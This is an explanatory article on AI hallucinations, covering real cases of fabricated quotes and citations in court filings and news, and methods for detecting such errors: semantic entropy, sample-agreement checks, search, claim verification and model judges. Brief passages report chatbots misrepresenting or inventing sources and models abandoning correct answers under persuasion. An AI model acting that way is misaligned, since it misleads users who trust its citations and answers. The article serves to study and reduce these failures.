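The publishers' lawyers noticed the error. In her *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), the judge called it "a plain and simple AI hallucination", struck out the paragraph that relied on it and wrote that it damaged the credibility of the whole statement. She thought the matter less serious than it had first appeared, because the article existed and a person had found it. But she could not see how a manual check had missed a completely different title.

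The second case began on April 14, 2026, when the New York Times published an article about the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney. It quoted the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling politicians who had left his party "turncoats" in a March speech. According to The Walrus' *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (2026), a reader looked up Poilievre's speeches from March and could not find the quotation, so she asked the reporter on social media the day after the article appeared where it came from.

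The newspaper corrected the article on May 1. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, the editors explained that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation, and that the reporter should have checked it. The corrected article quotes a speech from April, in which Poilievre did not use the word "turncoats". He did object to politicians switching parties, so a knowledgeable editor had little reason to question the false quotation.

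CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) describes a similar failure at the Sacramento Bee, whose owner, McClatchy, uses an AI tool to rewrite its reporters' articles for different audiences. One rewritten article mixed up the experiences of several women who had accused a politician of assault. The original reporters reviewed the new version and missed the mistake. A McClatchy executive said the reviewers had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor later changed a sentence because it didn't make clear which witness had made a statement.

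### Semantic entropy step by step

Software can look for a sign that a reader of one reply never sees, which is whether the model would give the same answer again. Semantic entropy, introduced earlier as a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning, turns this into a detector. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. **Sample.** The program asks the model the same question ten times at a temperature of 1. It also takes one reply at a temperature of 0.1, which serves as the answer to be judged.
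2. **Group.** A second model reads the question with two of the replies and decides whether each implies the other. If so, they go in the same group. The question has to be included because "The Matrix" is not a statement on its own, though it is one as an answer to "What destroys Unicron?"
3. **Measure.** The program adds up the probabilities of the replies in each group, or simply counts the replies if the model's probabilities are unavailable. It then computes the entropy of the groups.

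Suppose someone asks for a little-known person's birthday, and the ten replies give one date four times and two other dates three times each. The entropy is:

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09

The unit is the nat, which is used with natural logarithms. Ten different dates would give the maximum for ten samples, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Ten replies that all name the Allspark give zero. The program compares the result with a cut-off and can then withhold the answer, add a warning or start a search.

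Long replies need an extra stage, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues had software split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and, for each claim, write questions that it would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the software measured how well those answers agreed with one another and with the original claim.

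Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79. Entropy computed from wording alone scored 0.69, as did a probe of the models' internal activity. The method can raise false alarms when it groups answers too strictly. For example, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, and the program treated these as different answers.

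### Stable errors and recent detectors

If a model names the Allspark with probability a, the chance that ten samples all name it is a¹⁰. The table applies this formula to probabilities from earlier examples, assuming that all the remaining replies name the Matrix.

| Probability of "Allspark" | Chance that all ten samples say "Allspark" | Chance that all ten say "Matrix" |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Almost zero | 20% |
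| 69% | 2.4% | Almost zero |
| 98% | 82% | Almost zero |

Sampling nearly always reveals some disagreement at 69% and usually reveals none at 98%. In the first row, if the user received "Allspark" through an unlucky draw, there is a 20% chance that the ten new samples are all "Matrix", which also gives an entropy of zero and hides the error. The program therefore also has to compare the user's reply with the samples, as the method for biographies does. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is confidently and systematically wrong, which semantic entropy won't catch.

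Newer detectors that rely on repeated samples have the same blind spot. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* estimates how common each word of a reply is among the samples and treats unusual words as suspicious. In its simplest form, the probability of a word t is:

p(t) = (count of t + 1) / (total words + number of different words)

Suppose nine one-word samples are "Matrix", one is "Allspark", and the reply, which is also counted, contains "Allspark". The probability of "Allspark" is (2 + 1) / (11 + 2), or 23%, and that of "Matrix" is 77%. If all ten samples are "Allspark", its probability is 100% and nothing looks unusual. The full method also groups words with similar meanings. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, which proposes another detector, likewise describes confabulated answers as ones that conflict across repeated replies.

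Kalai and colleagues' open-rubric experiment included an agreement check that compares only two answers, which gives a rough idea of how well repeated sampling works with more recent chatbots. The shares follow from the results reported earlier for SimpleQA questions without a stated rubric.

| Model | Share of wrong answers removed | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 14% |
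| GPT-5 | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 8% |

Such a check is more useful when the model is often wrong. A detector might catch 68% of wrong answers and flag 14% of right ones. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 hard questions right, the detector flags 272 errors and 84 correct answers, so most of its warnings are justified. If the model gets 950 of 1,000 easier questions right, the same detector flags 34 errors and 133 correct answers, so about 80% of its warnings are false alarms. The answers would probably agree more often on easy questions, which would reduce the false alarms, but users who see many needless warnings may stop reading them.

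### Checking against sources

Checking an answer against a source can expose an error that the model repeats every time. The simplest way to do this is to let the chatbot search before it answers. Searching nearly eliminates errors about obscure, stable facts but helps less with news, as the results on SimpleQA Verified and the broadcasters' study of news answers showed.

#### Search and citations

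A search can fail by finding the wrong page. A program that checks the Allspark claim might search for "Allspark Unicron" and find a summary of *Predacons Rising*, the 2013 film in which the Allspark's container traps Unicron. The page would be accurate but about another film. Because the query takes its terms from the false claim, it tends to return pages that mention both names. A query for what destroys Unicron in the 1986 film would be safer.

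Developers can limit a chatbot's search to sources they have approved. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends this for medicine, partly because the system can decline to answer when the approved sources contain no evidence. This restriction would exclude a wiki of invented sequels, for example, but it would also leave questions unanswered when the approved collection is too small.

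A model can also find the right page and misreport it. An article on *Beast Machines* might explain that the series used "Matrix" and "Allspark" for the same afterlife. A model that overlooked the word "afterlife" could conclude that the two names are interchangeable and apply this to the 1986 film. The false Poilievre quotation was a similar error, since the tool turned a summary into words he never spoke.

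Citations are supposed to let readers catch such mistakes, but a citation may not support the sentence next to it. For example, a chatbot could take "Allspark" from its training and attach a link to a real page about the 1986 film. Warren and colleagues cite research showing that chatbots sometimes misrepresent their sources or invent them, and one of their interviewees had followed links to websites that did not exist.

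Even a bad citation can make an answer more persuasive. In studies that Warren and colleagues review, people were more confident when a chatbot's answers came with sources, but often did not open the links. Those who checked the sources became better at deciding when to rely on the chatbot, though they still relied on it too much. The interviewees preferred to see the relevant passage beside the claim so they didn't have to search a whole page for it. A passage from a plot summary that mentioned only the Matrix would make the Allspark error obvious.

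#### Claim-by-claim verification

Software can also make this comparison by splitting a reply into individual claims and checking each one, as in the tests of long answers. This shows which parts of a reply are doubtful, so a reader need not reject an otherwise correct account of Hot Rod because of one wrong name.

Small error rates add up over a long reply. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, its chance of rejecting at least one claim in a reply with 20 true ones is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Splitting a reply into separate claims can also remove context. "Unicron is trapped by the Allspark's container" is false of the 1986 film and true of *Predacons Rising*, so a checker can't judge the claim without the film's title.

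Claims that something exists or appears somewhere are particularly hard to check. Plot summaries don't list everything absent from a film, so a summary of the 1986 film doesn't state that the Allspark is missing. A cautious checker may therefore label "The Allspark appears in the 1986 film" as unsettled, like many of the claims in GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia articles. "The Allspark destroys Unicron" is easier to check because the summary identifies the object that destroys Unicron.

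A model can also check its own draft before finalising it, a method called chain-of-verification. For the Allspark claim, it could write a separate question about what destroys Unicron and compare the answer with the draft. This could work for facts that the model has learned but failed to use, as in Hu and colleagues' test with pairs of scientists. If the model has learned the falsehood, the separate answer will probably repeat it.

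#### A second model as judge

A second model may not make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two models each wrongly name the Allspark 15% of the time. If their errors are independent, the second will repeat only 15% of the first one's errors, and both will be wrong about 2% of the time. But most models learn from much of the same public text. If that raises the share of repeated errors to 60%, both will be wrong 9% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence than it seems.

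A judge with a reference answer, like the grader in SimpleQA, has a much easier task than one without. A judge that has no reference answer and reads the first model's explanation can be misled by it, just as the models in Nikeghbal and colleagues' study abandoned right answers when they saw an argument for a wrong one. A developer can reduce this risk by having the judge answer the question without seeing the first model's response, then comparing the two answers.

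### The Allspark claim under each check

The result of each check depends on how the error arose. The table compares errors from an unlucky sample, from a model that outputs "Allspark" in nearly every sample, and from a chatbot that copied the claim from a fan page.

| Check | Unlucky draw | Nearly every sample | Copied from a fan page |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader judges the wording | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, and the link may add credit |
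| Ten new samples, compared with the reply | Almost certainly catches it | Usually misses it | Misses it if every sample uses the same page |
| A separate question to the same model about what destroys Unicron | Probably catches it | Catches it only if the model recalls the Matrix this time | Catches it if the model answers without the page |
| A second model without search | Catches it unless that model makes the same error | The same, but a shared error is more likely | Catches it unless that model learned from the same page |
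| A plot summary of the 1986 film | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |

A plot summary works in every column because it doesn't depend on what any model has learned. Someone who suspects that the Matrix and the Allspark are names for the same object would also need to know that the word "Allspark" is newer than the film.
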